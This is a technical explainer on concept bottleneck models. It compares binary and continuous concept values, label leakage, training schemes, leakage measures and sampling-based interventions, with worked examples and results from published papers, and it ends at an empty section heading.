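# Hard binary versus soft continuous concepts in concept bottleneck models

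## What a concept bottleneck passes to the label predictor

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that makes its prediction in two steps. The concept predictor maps the input to a list of properties that people have named in advance, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the presence of a bone spur on an x-ray. The label predictor then maps that list to the final answer and has no other access to the input. This lets a person see which properties an answer is based on and correct the ones that are wrong.

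*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the standard form, but the idea is older. By 2009 researchers had built face and animal recognisers that used named attributes, but neural networks that predict the answer directly from pixels soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues turned such networks into bottleneck models with a small change. They resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and added a training penalty for each unit whose output differed from the human annotation of its concept. The model therefore needs concept annotations only during training.

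A concept bottleneck can pass the label predictor either continuous numbers or yes/no values. Continuous numbers often make the predicted labels more accurate, but they can carry information unrelated to the named concepts, and the model's builder has to decide how much of that information to accept.

Bird identification is the usual example. Given a photograph of a yellow warbler, the concept predictor, typically an image network, produces one score for each of 112 attributes, such as yellow primary colour and all-purpose bill shape. The label predictor, often a single linear layer, turns these scores into a probability for each of 200 species. Suppose the score for "primary colour: yellow" is too low and the model predicts another species. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) describes how a user who can see that the bird is yellow sets that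 concept to its true value, which raises the probability of yellow warbler.

This replacement is an intervention. It changes a number inside the model, which doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the bird itself. It also requires a bottleneck, where the label is computed from the concepts. In a network that predicts concepts and label side by side from shared features, changing a concept output doesn't affect the label.

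### Logit, probability, thresholded value, sample

For a yes/no concept, the concept predictor first computes a logit, an unbounded score that is positive when the concept is more likely present than absent. The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)), turns the logit ℓ into a probability. If the logit for "primary colour: yellow" is 1.5, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.223), or about 0.82. The model can pass on any of four values:

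| Form | Value passed on | Possible range | Contribution at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.5 | any real number | 3.0 |
| Probability | 0.82 | between 0 and 1 | 1.64 |
| Thresholded at 0.5 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 2 |
| Sampled | 1 with probability 0.82, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 0 |

Logits and probabilities are soft concepts. Thresholded and sampled values are hard concepts.

The right-hand column assumes a linear label predictor that gives the concept a weight of +2 for yellow warbler. If the logit were −1.5 instead, the contribution would be −3.0 for the logit, 0.36 for the probability and 0 for the thresholded value. An absent concept therefore lowers the species' score only when the model passes logits, and the reduction has no limit.

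Thresholding maps logits of 0.1 and 6 to the same value, 1. Sampling preserves some of the difference, since a concept with a logit of 0.1 comes out as 0 almost half the time, but a single draw is noisy. Models that sample therefore usually average their label predictions over many draws. This approximates marginalising over concepts, which means averaging the label predictions for all possible binary concept vectors, weighted by each vector's predicted probability.

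### Three ways to train the two parts

A concept bottleneck model consists of a concept predictor g and a label predictor f, and its output for an input x is f(g(x)). Each training example pairs x with its true concepts c and its true label y. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes.

Independent training fits g to predict the true concepts from the input and separately fits f to predict the label from the true concepts. The label predictor f receives g's outputs only at prediction time, and those outputs contain errors that were absent from f's training data.

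Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f on g's outputs, so f can adjust to the mistakes g tends to make.

Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising, over the training examples,

L = L_label(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where the sum runs over the concepts. The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts relative to label accuracy: as λ approaches 0 the model becomes an ordinary black box, and as λ grows without bound the result approaches sequential training.

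A small λ can still give the concepts substantial weight. For birds, Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01, the value with the best label accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high on validation data. Because the concept loss is a sum of 112 terms, the average concept loss has a weight of about 1.1 in the formula as written. Vandenhirtz and colleagues put the weight on the label term instead, so a larger value in their paper favours the label.

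Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, give the usual summary of the trade-off between joint and independent training. Joint training often classifies best, but its concepts can drift from their intended meanings. Independent training ties concepts most closely to the annotations, with the drawback of a mismatch between training and prediction.

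The worry about drift concerns leakage, which is information about the label that reaches the label predictor through the concept values but is not contained in the true concept labels. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) writes this condition as I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), meaning the value passed on for concept i has more mutual information with the label than the true concept has.

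### "Hard" and "soft" from paper to paper

Papers disagree on whether "soft" concepts are logits or probabilities. In their bird experiments, Koh and colleagues pass logits to the label predictor under sequential and joint training, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues accordingly describe the "soft" CBM as one whose bottleneck consists of logits. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) uses "soft" for probabilities, as does *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026). Espinosa Zarlenga likewise equates soft with sigmoidal and lists logit-based models separately. An earlier definition in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) covers both, because it requires only a real-valued quantity that expresses confidence in the concept.

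*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), a suite of tests for these models, uses "soft" most broadly. Its "soft CBMs" include concept embedding models, which pass a vector of numbers for each concept. "Continuous" is also ambiguous. In *AnyBottle* (2026), it means concept scores normalised by percentile, which are neither logits nor probabilities.

When Koh and colleagues connected a jointly trained label predictor to probabilities instead of logits, with λ unchanged, its error on birds rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that the sigmoid's squashing makes optimisation harder. A result for "soft concepts" may therefore hold for logits but not for probabilities, or the reverse.

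Papers use "hard" for models that differ in how they are trained and how they produce binary concepts. Havasi and colleagues train their hard model independently, so the label predictor learns from true binary concepts, and at prediction time the model averages over sampled ones. Vandenhirtz and colleagues credit the hard CBM to that paper but train their own version jointly, using an approximation that lets gradients pass through binary samples. Park also trains the hard CBM end to end. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) obtains hard concepts by thresholding probabilities instead of sampling from the concept distribution.

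Independent training prevents the label loss from affecting the concept predictor, whereas joint training lets the label loss shape it, even though every value that crosses the bottleneck is 0 or 1. Reported label accuracy also differs widely between the two kinds of hard CBM. On the same bird dataset, Havasi and colleagues report 79.5% for theirs and Vandenhirtz and colleagues report 67.7%, but the image networks and label predictors also differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of training alone.

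The terms are usable if "hard" means only that a concept's value is 0 or 1, and "soft" means only that it is continuous. Anyone describing a model then also has to specify whether a soft value is a logit or a probability, whether a hard value comes from a threshold or a sample, and which scheme was used to train the concept predictor and the label predictor.

### The bird dataset and the early warning score

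Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) is one of two datasets that recur in comparisons of hard and soft concepts. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each labeled with 312 binary attributes. A single crowdworker, not a birding expert, supplied each annotation, and the labels are noisy. For example, one worker may label a belly red where another would label it reddish-brown.

Koh and colleagues cleaned the annotations by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. They kept the attributes present in at least ten species after the vote, which left 112. Many of these describe the same body part. For instance, solid, striped and multi-coloured back patterns are three separate concepts. Experiments commonly correct such a group together.

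As a side effect of the vote, all birds of a species share one concept vector, including females and juveniles that look different and birds whose belly is out of view. This affects nearly every result on CUB. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that the true concepts distinguish all the classes, so they are complete in the sense that they contain all the information the photograph gives about the species. But the concept labels also act as a code for the species, so a network can score well by recognising the species and reproducing its code.

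Alshami and colleagues tested six CUB-trained models on synthetic images that swap one attribute of a bird for another. The models scored between 28% and 34% on detecting the new attribute, which is below chance and consistent with their having memorised whole concept vectors. High concept accuracy on CUB is therefore weak evidence that a model detects each attribute separately.

The second dataset is a hospital task that Havasi and colleagues built from MIMIC-III, a database of patient records. The model predicts an early warning score, which signals abnormal vital signs that often precede deterioration or cardiac arrest. The score runs from 0 to 15, giving 16 classes. The data cover 17,289 patients at 796,250 time steps, with 13 input features, and no patient appears in both the training and test sets.

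MIMIC-III has no concept annotations, so Havasi and colleagues defined 22 synthetic concepts from five vital signs: blood pressure, temperature, respiratory rate, heart rate and oxygen saturation. Each deviation adds points to the score according to its severity, such as 3 for severe hypotension and 1 for mild fever. Here too the concept set is complete, but this time the concepts can differ between time steps with the same score, because different deviations can add up to the same total. The concepts are less realistic because no clinician labelled them.

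*Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also derives an early warning task from MIMIC-III, but with 5 concepts and a yes/no label for whether at least two vital signs have crossed a threshold. The two tasks have similar names, but results on this one are not evidence about the 22-concept task.

### Two meanings of concept accuracy

Papers use "concept accuracy" for two quantities. Koh, Vandenhirtz and Park report per-concept accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions for each concept, averaged over the concepts. Havasi and colleagues report all-concepts accuracy, which is the share of inputs for which the model predicts every concept correctly.

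Per-concept accuracy can be much higher than the share of photographs on which a model gets every concept right. Suppose a model gets each of 112 concepts right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that all 112 are right on a given photograph is 0.95¹¹², or about 0.3%, so two papers using different measures could report 95% and 0.3% for the same model.

The per-concept error rate does not determine how often a model gets all 112 concepts right, because errors are not independent. The independently trained bird model of Koh and colleagues has a per-concept error of 3.4%. If its errors were independent, it would get all 112 concepts right in about 2% of photographs (0.966¹¹²). Havasi and colleagues, who replicated that work with the same preprocessing, measured 48.1%. The likely reason is that concepts are labelled by species, so a network that recognises the species tends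 to get all 112 right, and one that mistakes the species gets several wrong together.

Per-concept accuracy on CUB is so high that it barely distinguishes between models. Park reports 95.20% for the soft CBM and 95.15% for the hard one, and five of the six models that Alshami and colleagues tested score 95% or 96%. The scores are high partly because most concept labels are negative. Koh and colleagues report an average of about one positive label to nine negative ones, so a predictor that always answered "absent" would be about 90% accurate without detecting any concepts.

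All-concepts accuracy ranges from 0.1% to 81.4% among the bird models of Havasi and colleagues. The range is this wide because the metric treats one wrong belly colour the same as fifty wrong attributes. That distinction matters to someone planning interventions, since a single correction fixes the belly colour but fifty wrong attributes may take dozens.

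## What soft values carry and what binary values stop

Concept accuracy depends only on which side of a cut-off, usually 0.5, each predicted probability falls. If a concept is present, predictions of 0.88 and 0.92 therefore count as equally correct. But a label predictor that receives soft concepts uses the probabilities themselves, so a difference as small as 0.04 can be enough for it to infer the label.

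### Cats, dogs, fur and tails

Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using two concepts, fur and a tail. Every animal in the data has both, so the true concepts are (1, 1) for every image and don't help predict the label. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with heads and tails, in which small differences between two probabilities separate the animals even though their true concepts are the same.

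Suppose the concept predictor outputs 0.90 for both concepts on every image. Its concept loss, the cross-entropy summed over the two concepts, is −2 ln 0.90 = 0.2107 nats. If the outputs change to (0.92, 0.88) for cats and (0.88, 0.92) for dogs, the loss rises by about 0.0005, to −ln 0.92 − ln 0.88 = 0.2112 nats, and concept accuracy stays at 100%.

The label predictor can now subtract the tail value from the fur value, which gives +0.04 for a cat and −0.04 for a dog. A weight of 100 on this difference gives a label logit of +4 or −4. This cuts the label loss from ln 2 = 0.693, the loss from giving each label a probability of 0.5, to ln(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.018. The model classifies every animal correctly, even though having fur or a tail does not distinguish cats from dogs.

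Joint training favours this shift for any λ below about 1,370, the ratio of the label loss saved to the concept loss added. With a larger λ, a small enough gap still lowers the total loss if nothing limits the label predictor's weights, because halving the gap cuts the added concept loss to a quarter, while doubling the label predictor's weight keeps the label loss the same. Passing logits instead of probabilities reduces the weight needed. The logits of 0.92 and 0.88 are 2.44 and 1.99, so a weight of about 9 on the logits has the same effect as a weight of 100 on the probabilities.

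Thresholding at 0.5 turns both pairs into (1, 1). The signal is gone, and the label loss returns to 0.693.

Sampling binary values is less thorough and lets some information about the label through. A cat is sampled as "fur, no tail" in 11% of draws and as "tail, no fur" in 7%, and for a dog the percentages are reversed. A label predictor could learn to predict "cat" for fur without a tail, "dog" for a tail without fur, and 50% each for anything else. Averaged over many draws, its probability of "cat" would be 52% for cats and 48% for dogs. The more probable label would always be correct, but with a probability of only 52%.

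| What the label predictor receives | Concept loss | Lowest label loss shown |
|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.90) for every animal | 0.2107 | 0.693 |
| Shifted probabilities | 0.2112 | 0.018 |
| Shifted probabilities, thresholded | 0.2112 | 0.693 |
| Shifted probabilities, sampled and averaged | 0.2112 | 0.654 |

Averaging cannot widen the gap of 0.04, because each averaged prediction lies between 0 and 1, but a weight on a soft value can, because it is unbounded.

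### Leakage when the label plays no part in training the concepts

In the example, the label loss pushes the concept outputs apart. Sequential training removes that push because it finishes training the concept predictor before it starts training the label predictor. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft concepts still leak information under sequential training.

One experiment used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with every 4 and 5 removed and equal numbers of odd and even digits remaining. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", so both were false for every image in training and testing. A concept predictor was trained on these labels and frozen, and then a label predictor was trained to tell odd from even using only the concept predictor's two probabilities. The true concepts are constant, so they allow at most 50% accuracy, but the label predictor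 reached 69%.

A classifier's probability for a concept depends on how far the input lies from the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from "absent" to "present". Neither a 1 nor a 6 is a 4, but one may lie closer to the boundary for "4" and so get a slightly higher probability. Each soft concept therefore works as a rough coordinate that locates the image among the others. With a few such coordinates, the label predictor can learn boundaries unrelated to the concepts.

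Mahinpei and colleagues checked this by comparing the outputs with the first principal component of the images, the direction along which the images vary most. The correlation was −0.72 for the "is a 4" output and −0.67 for the "is a 5" output. Position along that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. Thresholding the outputs would have removed the effect, because every probability below 0.5 would become 0.

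Their second experiment used concepts that do bear on the label. The data had two numerical features and three mutually exclusive concepts, with 300 examples of each, and the boundary between the two labels cut across the concepts. About 60% of examples had the positive label. The concept predictor picked the right concept 87.0% of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues then compared how well a small network could predict the label from different inputs:

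| Input | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Predicted concepts, sigmoid outputs | 89.5% |
| Predicted concepts, linear outputs | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

Accuracy was thus 21 percentage points higher with imperfect concept predictions than with the correct concepts. When Mahinpei and colleagues plotted the three linear outputs, the points lay on a plane and kept nearly the same arrangement as the original features. The outputs were labelled as concepts but carried most of the information in the input.

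The sigmoid lowered the accuracy to 89.5% by distorting that arrangement, which made the label boundary harder to learn. It doesn't erase information in principle, because inverting it recovers the score. The size of the leak therefore depends on choices such as the output function, the architecture and the learning rate. Neither the 95.9% nor the 89.5% label accuracy measures how relevant the three concepts are.

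### Telling a leak from honest uncertainty

Some of the extra information in a soft concept belongs there. If a branch hides half of a bird's belly, a probability of 0.6 for "red belly" is a fair report, and a label predictor should rely on it less than on a 0.99. When the label depends on the image only through the concepts, the best possible prediction comes from marginalising over them:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) · p(c | x).

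This formula requires the concept probabilities, which thresholding discards. A gap in label accuracy between a soft and a hard model can therefore come from leakage, the loss of genuine uncertainty about the concepts, or both.

To isolate the leak, *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* defines it as a conditional mutual information, I(y; soft | hard):

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

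H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the label y given the hard concepts c, and H(y | ĉ, c) is the uncertainty given both c and the soft values ĉ. The difference is the information about the label that the soft values add to the hard concepts. For the cats and dogs it is one bit, or 0.693 nats, because the soft values determine the label and the hard concepts give no information about it. In the parity experiment, an accuracy of 69% on a balanced label implies a difference of at least 0.11 bits.

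The formula measures leakage only when c is the true concepts rather than the thresholded predictions. Suppose the label equals one concept and the concept predictor is well calibrated, so the concept is present in 60% of the images where it outputs 0.6. Half of the images get 0.6 and half get 0.95. Thresholding turns all of these values into 1, so if c is the thresholded value, the soft values add 0.14 bits of information about the label. All of that information comes from the predictor's calibrated uncertainty about the concept, so none of it is leakage. If c is the true concept, the soft values add nothing, because the true concept already determines the label.

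*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates the two terms with two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other from the true and predicted concepts together. The difference between their average log losses is the estimated leakage. On synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly moved in the right direction, and gradient-boosted trees gave the steadiest results. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for true leakage and shows how noisy such estimates can be on small datasets.

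The tree-based method grows a decision tree on the true concepts and then tests whether soft values can split its leaves further. Any such split must use information that the binary concepts lack. The method first calibrates the concept probabilities so that a person can read a rule such as "probability above 0.8" as a statement about confidence. Calibration doesn't remove leakage, though. Platt scaling, the usual calibration method for binary concepts, applies an increasing function to the logit, so different outputs stay different.

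The measure I(y; ĉ | c) cannot detect leakage on the bird data or the 22-concept early-warning task. In both, the true concepts determine the label, so H(y | c) is zero and the measured leakage is also zero, whatever the soft values contain.

Measures that score each concept separately avoid this problem. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compute how much more information each predicted concept gives about the label than the true concept does, as a share of the label's entropy. In one example, the label is positive when either of two concepts is present, so the two concepts fully determine the label. Yet in a jointly trained soft model with λ = 0.01, the output for the first concept strongly predicted both the label and the second concept. On the bird data, when every concept was set to its true value, soft models were less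 accurate than a label predictor trained on true concepts, and the score had a correlation of 0.72 with this gap.

### Meaningless binary concepts can still be useful

Thresholding keeps which side of each decision boundary an image is on, but discards how far it is from the boundary. With many boundaries, the sides alone describe the image's position fairly well, as Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated using concepts that had no meaning.

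They used 500 images each of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and again asked for parity. Each concept came from a random hyperplane, a flat boundary through the space of pixel values, with images on one side labelled true and the rest false. They trained label predictors on the binary labels and, separately, on the probabilities from a concept predictor that had learned those labels. Accuracies are averages over ten runs:

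| Random concepts | Hard | Soft | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

A similar network with access to all the pixels reaches 99%. Soft concepts approach that figure as more are added, while hard ones level off. Going from 50 to 100 concepts adds 2.7 points for soft values and 0.1 for hard ones.

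*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) cites Mahinpei and colleagues for the claim that hard concepts "cause significantly more leakage as compared to soft representations". The table shows the reverse at every number of concepts. Makonnen and colleagues describe the result correctly, saying that hard concepts also leak, but less than soft ones.

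The hard concepts may not have shown even "weaker leakage". Mahinpei and colleagues appear to have used the hyperplane labels as the hard inputs, rather than thresholded predictions. If so, the label predictor received only the true concepts, and there was no leakage by definition. The experiment does show that a large set of arbitrary yes/no facts about an image can predict its label. High label accuracy from binary concepts therefore does not prove that the concepts are relevant or that their names explain the prediction.

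Sun and colleagues go further and argue that hard models leak. They base this on the random-hyperplane experiment, in which adding meaningless hard concepts improves accuracy. That result is a good reason to choose concepts carefully, but it doesn't show that binary values carry anything beyond the concepts. In their leakage test, they remove the most important concepts one after another and treat a fast drop in accuracy as a sign of little leakage. This doesn't show that binary values leak either, because none of the models compared passes binary values.

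The proposed remedy replaces the trained label predictor with a fixed table of zeros and ones that lists which concepts belong to which class, and scores each class by adding up the probabilities of its concepts. With fur and a tail listed for both animals, a cat image scores 0.92 + 0.88 = 1.80 for both "cat" and "dog". The difference of 0.04 is still in the values, but the table has no weight of 100 to amplify it. The table guarantees equal scores only for classes that share all their concepts. If each class also has concepts of its own, the label loss can still train the concept predictor to raise the probabilities of those concepts for reasons unrelated to whether they are visible.

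### Using concepts as a code

Eight bits can distinguish 256 classes, more than enough for 200 bird species, so a bottleneck of 112 binary concepts could encode the label many times over. Whether a model does this depends on what training rewards.

In the cat and dog example, a hard model could distinguish the classes by predicting "no tail" for every dog. The probability of a tail then has to fall from 0.90 to below 0.5 on every dog, which adds at least 0.29 nats to the average concept loss, about 600 times as much as the soft shift adds. It also makes a quarter of all concept predictions wrong. In joint training, these false predictions lower the total loss only if λ is below about 2.4, compared with 1,370 for the soft shift.

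A λ below 2.4 is not unusual, though. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 in their joint bird model, and a similar weight in a hard model would not by itself prevent such a code from lowering the training loss. On the bird data, the code would add little because the true concepts already identify the species. The risk is greater when the concepts leave much of the label undetermined (see "When the concepts do not determine the label").

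A code made of binary values does show up in concept accuracy, but the effect can be small. If 8 of 112 concepts served as a code and were wrong half the time, average per-concept accuracy would fall by less than 4 percentage points. Measuring accuracy separately for each concept, or for each concept within each class, would show the problem much more clearly.

### Mistakes that differ between classes

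Binary predictions can carry label information even when nobody trained them to. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, and every animal has a tail, so the true concept doesn't help predict the label. A tail detector trained without class labels misses the tail on 20% of dogs and 2% of cats, perhaps because more of the dogs have short tails. Dogs then make up 91% of the images with a predicted "no tail". A label predictor that answers "dog" for those images and "cat" for the rest is right 59% of the time.

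This is leakage in the strict sense, since the information is absent from the true concepts. A threshold doesn't stop it, because the side of the threshold an image falls on carries the information. Sequential training doesn't stop it either, because it fits the label predictor to the concept predictor's outputs, including their mistakes. Under independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts, in which every animal has a tail, so it can't learn that a missing tail means "dog".

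### The scores behind the threshold

Binary values limit what reaches the label predictor, but they don't limit what is in the scores from which the model computes them, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Ordinary training requires the score for a concept to contain enough information to predict that concept, but the score can also contain other information. Applying a threshold afterwards doesn't remove that information from the score.

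The test used two sets of synthetic images, MPI3D and Shapes3D, with an object's shape as the label. The concept list left out some factors needed to work out the shape, namely the object's horizontal position in MPI3D and the colours of the floor and walls in Shapes3D. The test then measured how much of the uncertainty about these missing factors the concept scores removed, beyond what the true concepts explain.

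The tests included a standard soft model, an autoregressive model that predicts binary concepts one after another, and a stochastic model that samples them from a distribution that allows correlations between concepts.

| Model | Withheld information in the scores (MPI3D / Shapes3D) | Label accuracy (MPI3D / Shapes3D) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 28.1% / 18.1% | 99.9% / 100.0% |
| Autoregressive | 28.2% / 18.4% | 24.2% / 29.7% |
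| Stochastic | 24.3% / 21.8% | 24.2% / 29.7% |

The scores of all three models contain similar amounts of withheld information. Only the soft model's label predictor could use it, which is why that model reached near-perfect accuracy while the other two stayed below 30%. All three models predicted every concept correctly on these datasets, so the binary values matched the true concepts and had no errors that could leak the label.

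Almudévar and colleagues also trained a model with a penalty on any information in a score beyond its concept, and the result supports this reading. At the strictest setting, the penalty removed essentially all the withheld information, and label accuracy fell to 24.9% and 30.1%. Two different methods, one acting on the scores and the other on the values computed from them, therefore gave nearly the same accuracy, which is presumably about what the concepts alone can support.

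The scores from which a hard model computes its binary values can contain the same unnamed information as a soft model's scores, even though the hard model's label predictor receives only the binary values. This matters when the scores are used elsewhere. An interface might display "tail: present (0.88)" to show how sure the model is, or a developer might reuse the scores in another model.

### When binary concepts close the channel

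Parisini and colleagues state that hard models cannot leak "by definition", while Sun and colleagues hold that they do. The disagreement is partly about which models count as hard. Parisini and colleagues use "hard" only for models with binary concepts and independent training, and their leakage scores for these models stayed close to zero across several datasets. That definition excludes the jointly trained hard models of Vandenhirtz and colleagues and of Park.

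Binary values and independent training block different routes:

| Values passed on | Training | How label information can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | Joint | Small differences that the label loss creates and the label predictor amplifies |
| Soft | Sequential | Small differences that reflect an image's distance from the decision boundaries |
| Thresholded | Joint | Concepts bent into a code; mistakes that differ between classes |
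| Thresholded | Sequential | Mistakes that differ between classes |
| Thresholded | Independent | No route that the label predictor could have learned to use |

The claim that binary concepts close the channel is thus true without qualification when the concept predictor makes no mistakes, as on MPI3D and Shapes3D. It also holds when thresholding is combined with independent training, although mistakes in the predicted concepts may still contain label information that the label predictor has not been trained to use.

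When a model samples binary concepts and averages the resulting predictions, the averages also vary with the underlying concept probabilities. A label predictor trained independently has not learned to turn that variation into a signal, but one trained jointly with the concept predictor may have, within the limit that averaging imposes.

None of this guards against a badly chosen concept list. If the annotations encode the label, as the species-level annotations of the bird data do, the concepts themselves carry the label through the bottleneck, so no leakage measure will detect it.

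### Two tests: shuffled labels and revealed concepts

The argument does not settle what happens in jointly trained hard models, because the loss may or may not favour a code. Park proposed two ways to find out and applied them in November 2026 to models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. A language model supplied the concepts, 143 for CIFAR-10 and 892 for CIFAR-100. The concept labels came from CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image.

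The shuffled-label test gives each training image the complete concept vector of another, randomly chosen image and retrains the model with the same settings. The concepts remain as common as before and occur in the same combinations, but their labels carry no information about the image or its class. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Any accuracy above chance must come from class information that passes through the concept values in some other way.

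On CIFAR-100, Park's hard model scored 1.0%, exactly chance. The stochastic model scored 5.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points over three runs. On CIFAR-10 both scored between 12% and 13%, slightly above chance.

By contrast, the label-free model still reached 65.3% on CIFAR-100 after shuffling, about the same as the 64.8% that Park reports for it with correct concept labels. Its accuracy evidently hardly depends on what the concepts mean. This type of model needs no human annotations. It learns concept scores by matching CLIP's similarities, standardises them and passes them on as continuous values. Standardising may help explain the result, since it stretches even tiny variations in a score to a fixed size, much as the weight of 100 does in the cats and dogs example.

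Park trained the hard model jointly, so the label loss acted on the concepts, and 892 binary values are more than enough to distinguish 100 classes. The model still didn't develop a usable code. This is evidence about one set of training choices, including the concept-loss weight and the method for passing gradients through binary samples (see "Training through a binary step"). A builder who lowers the concept-loss weight would need to run the test again.

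The second test leaves the training labels intact and compares a model's accuracy using its predicted concepts with its accuracy after every concept is set to its true value. If the label predictor uses what the concepts mean, correcting them should raise accuracy or leave it unchanged. If it depends on other information in the predicted values, the correction removes that information and accuracy falls.

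| Model | CIFAR-10: own concepts → all revealed | CIFAR-100: own concepts → all revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 86.7% → 89.3% | 62.0% → 75.1% |
| Stochastic | 85.5% → 89.3% | 64.3% → 75.1% |

The label-free model has no binary values to correct, so Park set each score to its average among training images with the same concept label. Accuracy fell sharply. In a related experiment, revealing 50 randomly chosen concepts was enough to lower accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.8% to 61.2% on CIFAR-100.

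A model can pass the shuffled-label test and still leak information through its mistakes when trained on correct labels, because shuffling removes any real connection between image and concept, and with it the mistakes that differ between classes. Revealing all the concepts would remove that leak, but the accuracy gained by correcting wrong concepts can hide the resulting drop. A 13-point increase on CIFAR-100 therefore rules out a heavy dependence on leaked information, but not a slight one.

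Park's comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of binary values. It has no ordinary soft model with the same concept labels and training as the hard one, and the label-free model differs from the others in more than the form of its concepts. The hard model scored at chance on CIFAR-100, but the stochastic model scored above chance even though it also passes binary samples to its label predictor. Binary values alone therefore don't always reduce a model to chance.

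## Predicting and correcting with thresholded, sampled and soft concepts

Suppose a concept predictor gives "red belly" a probability of 0.6 for a photograph. The label predictor, trained on true concepts, gives a certain species a probability of 0.95 if the belly is red and 0.05 if it isn't. The model can combine these numbers in three ways.

In this example, the concept has a predicted probability of 0.6, and the species has a probability of 0.95 if the concept is present and 0.05 if it is absent. Thresholding at 0.5 turns the 0.6 into a 1, so the species gets 0.95. Marginalising weights the two cases by their probability, which gives 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. A soft model feeds 0.6 directly into the label predictor. If that predictor is the logistic function σ(5.89c − 2.94), which returns 0.95 at c = 1 and 0.05 at c = 0, the species gets about 0.64.

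| Concept probability | Thresholded | Marginalised | Fed in directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

If the 0.6 is calibrated, so that 60% of birds with this score have a red belly, and the photograph offers no other evidence about the species, then 0.59 is the correct answer. All three methods pick the same label here, so their label accuracy is the same, but thresholding has a higher expected log loss, at 1.26 nats compared with 0.68 for each of the others.

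With several uncertain concepts, thresholding can also change the label. Suppose a species requires three independent concepts, each with a probability of 0.6. Thresholding marks all three as present, so the model predicts the species, although the chance that all three are present is only 0.6³, or about 22%.

Feeding in the probabilities can also give poor predictions, because a label predictor trained only on zeros and ones was not trained to average sensibly between them. For example, a logistic label predictor with a weight of 10 for each of three concepts and an offset of −25 handles true concepts well, returning 99.3% when all three are present and 0.7% when two are. But when each concept has a probability of 0.6, it computes 18 − 25 = −7 and returns 0.1%, whereas marginalising gives 22%.

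### How many samples to draw

Marginalising exactly over K binary concepts takes 2^K terms. That is 4.2 million for the 22 concepts of the early warning task and about 5 × 10³³ for the 112 bird concepts. Models therefore draw M binary vectors from the predicted concept distribution and average the label predictions:

p(y | x) ≈ (1/M) · Σₘ p(y | c⁽ᵐ⁾), with each c⁽ᵐ⁾ drawn from p(c | x).

Havasi and colleagues use 200 samples. The compute-heavy image network runs once per photograph, and only the small label predictor runs on every sample.

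Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, use five samples. In the red-belly example, each sample contributes either 0.95 or 0.05, so an average of five has a standard deviation of 0.20 around the correct 0.59. In 32% of runs, the average falls below 0.5 and the predicted label flips. With 200 samples, the standard deviation is 0.03 and the label flips in less than 1% of runs. Five samples may be enough when most concept probabilities are close to 0 or 1, but a poor result with so few may reflect sampling noise rather than a disadvantage of binary concepts.

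Later papers sometimes confuse sampling with thresholding. Almudévar and colleagues say that the hard model from Havasi and colleagues thresholds each probability at 0.5, but in the original paper the model averages over samples. A replication based on the later description would discard the concept predictor's uncertainty.

### Why averaging does not let the leak back in

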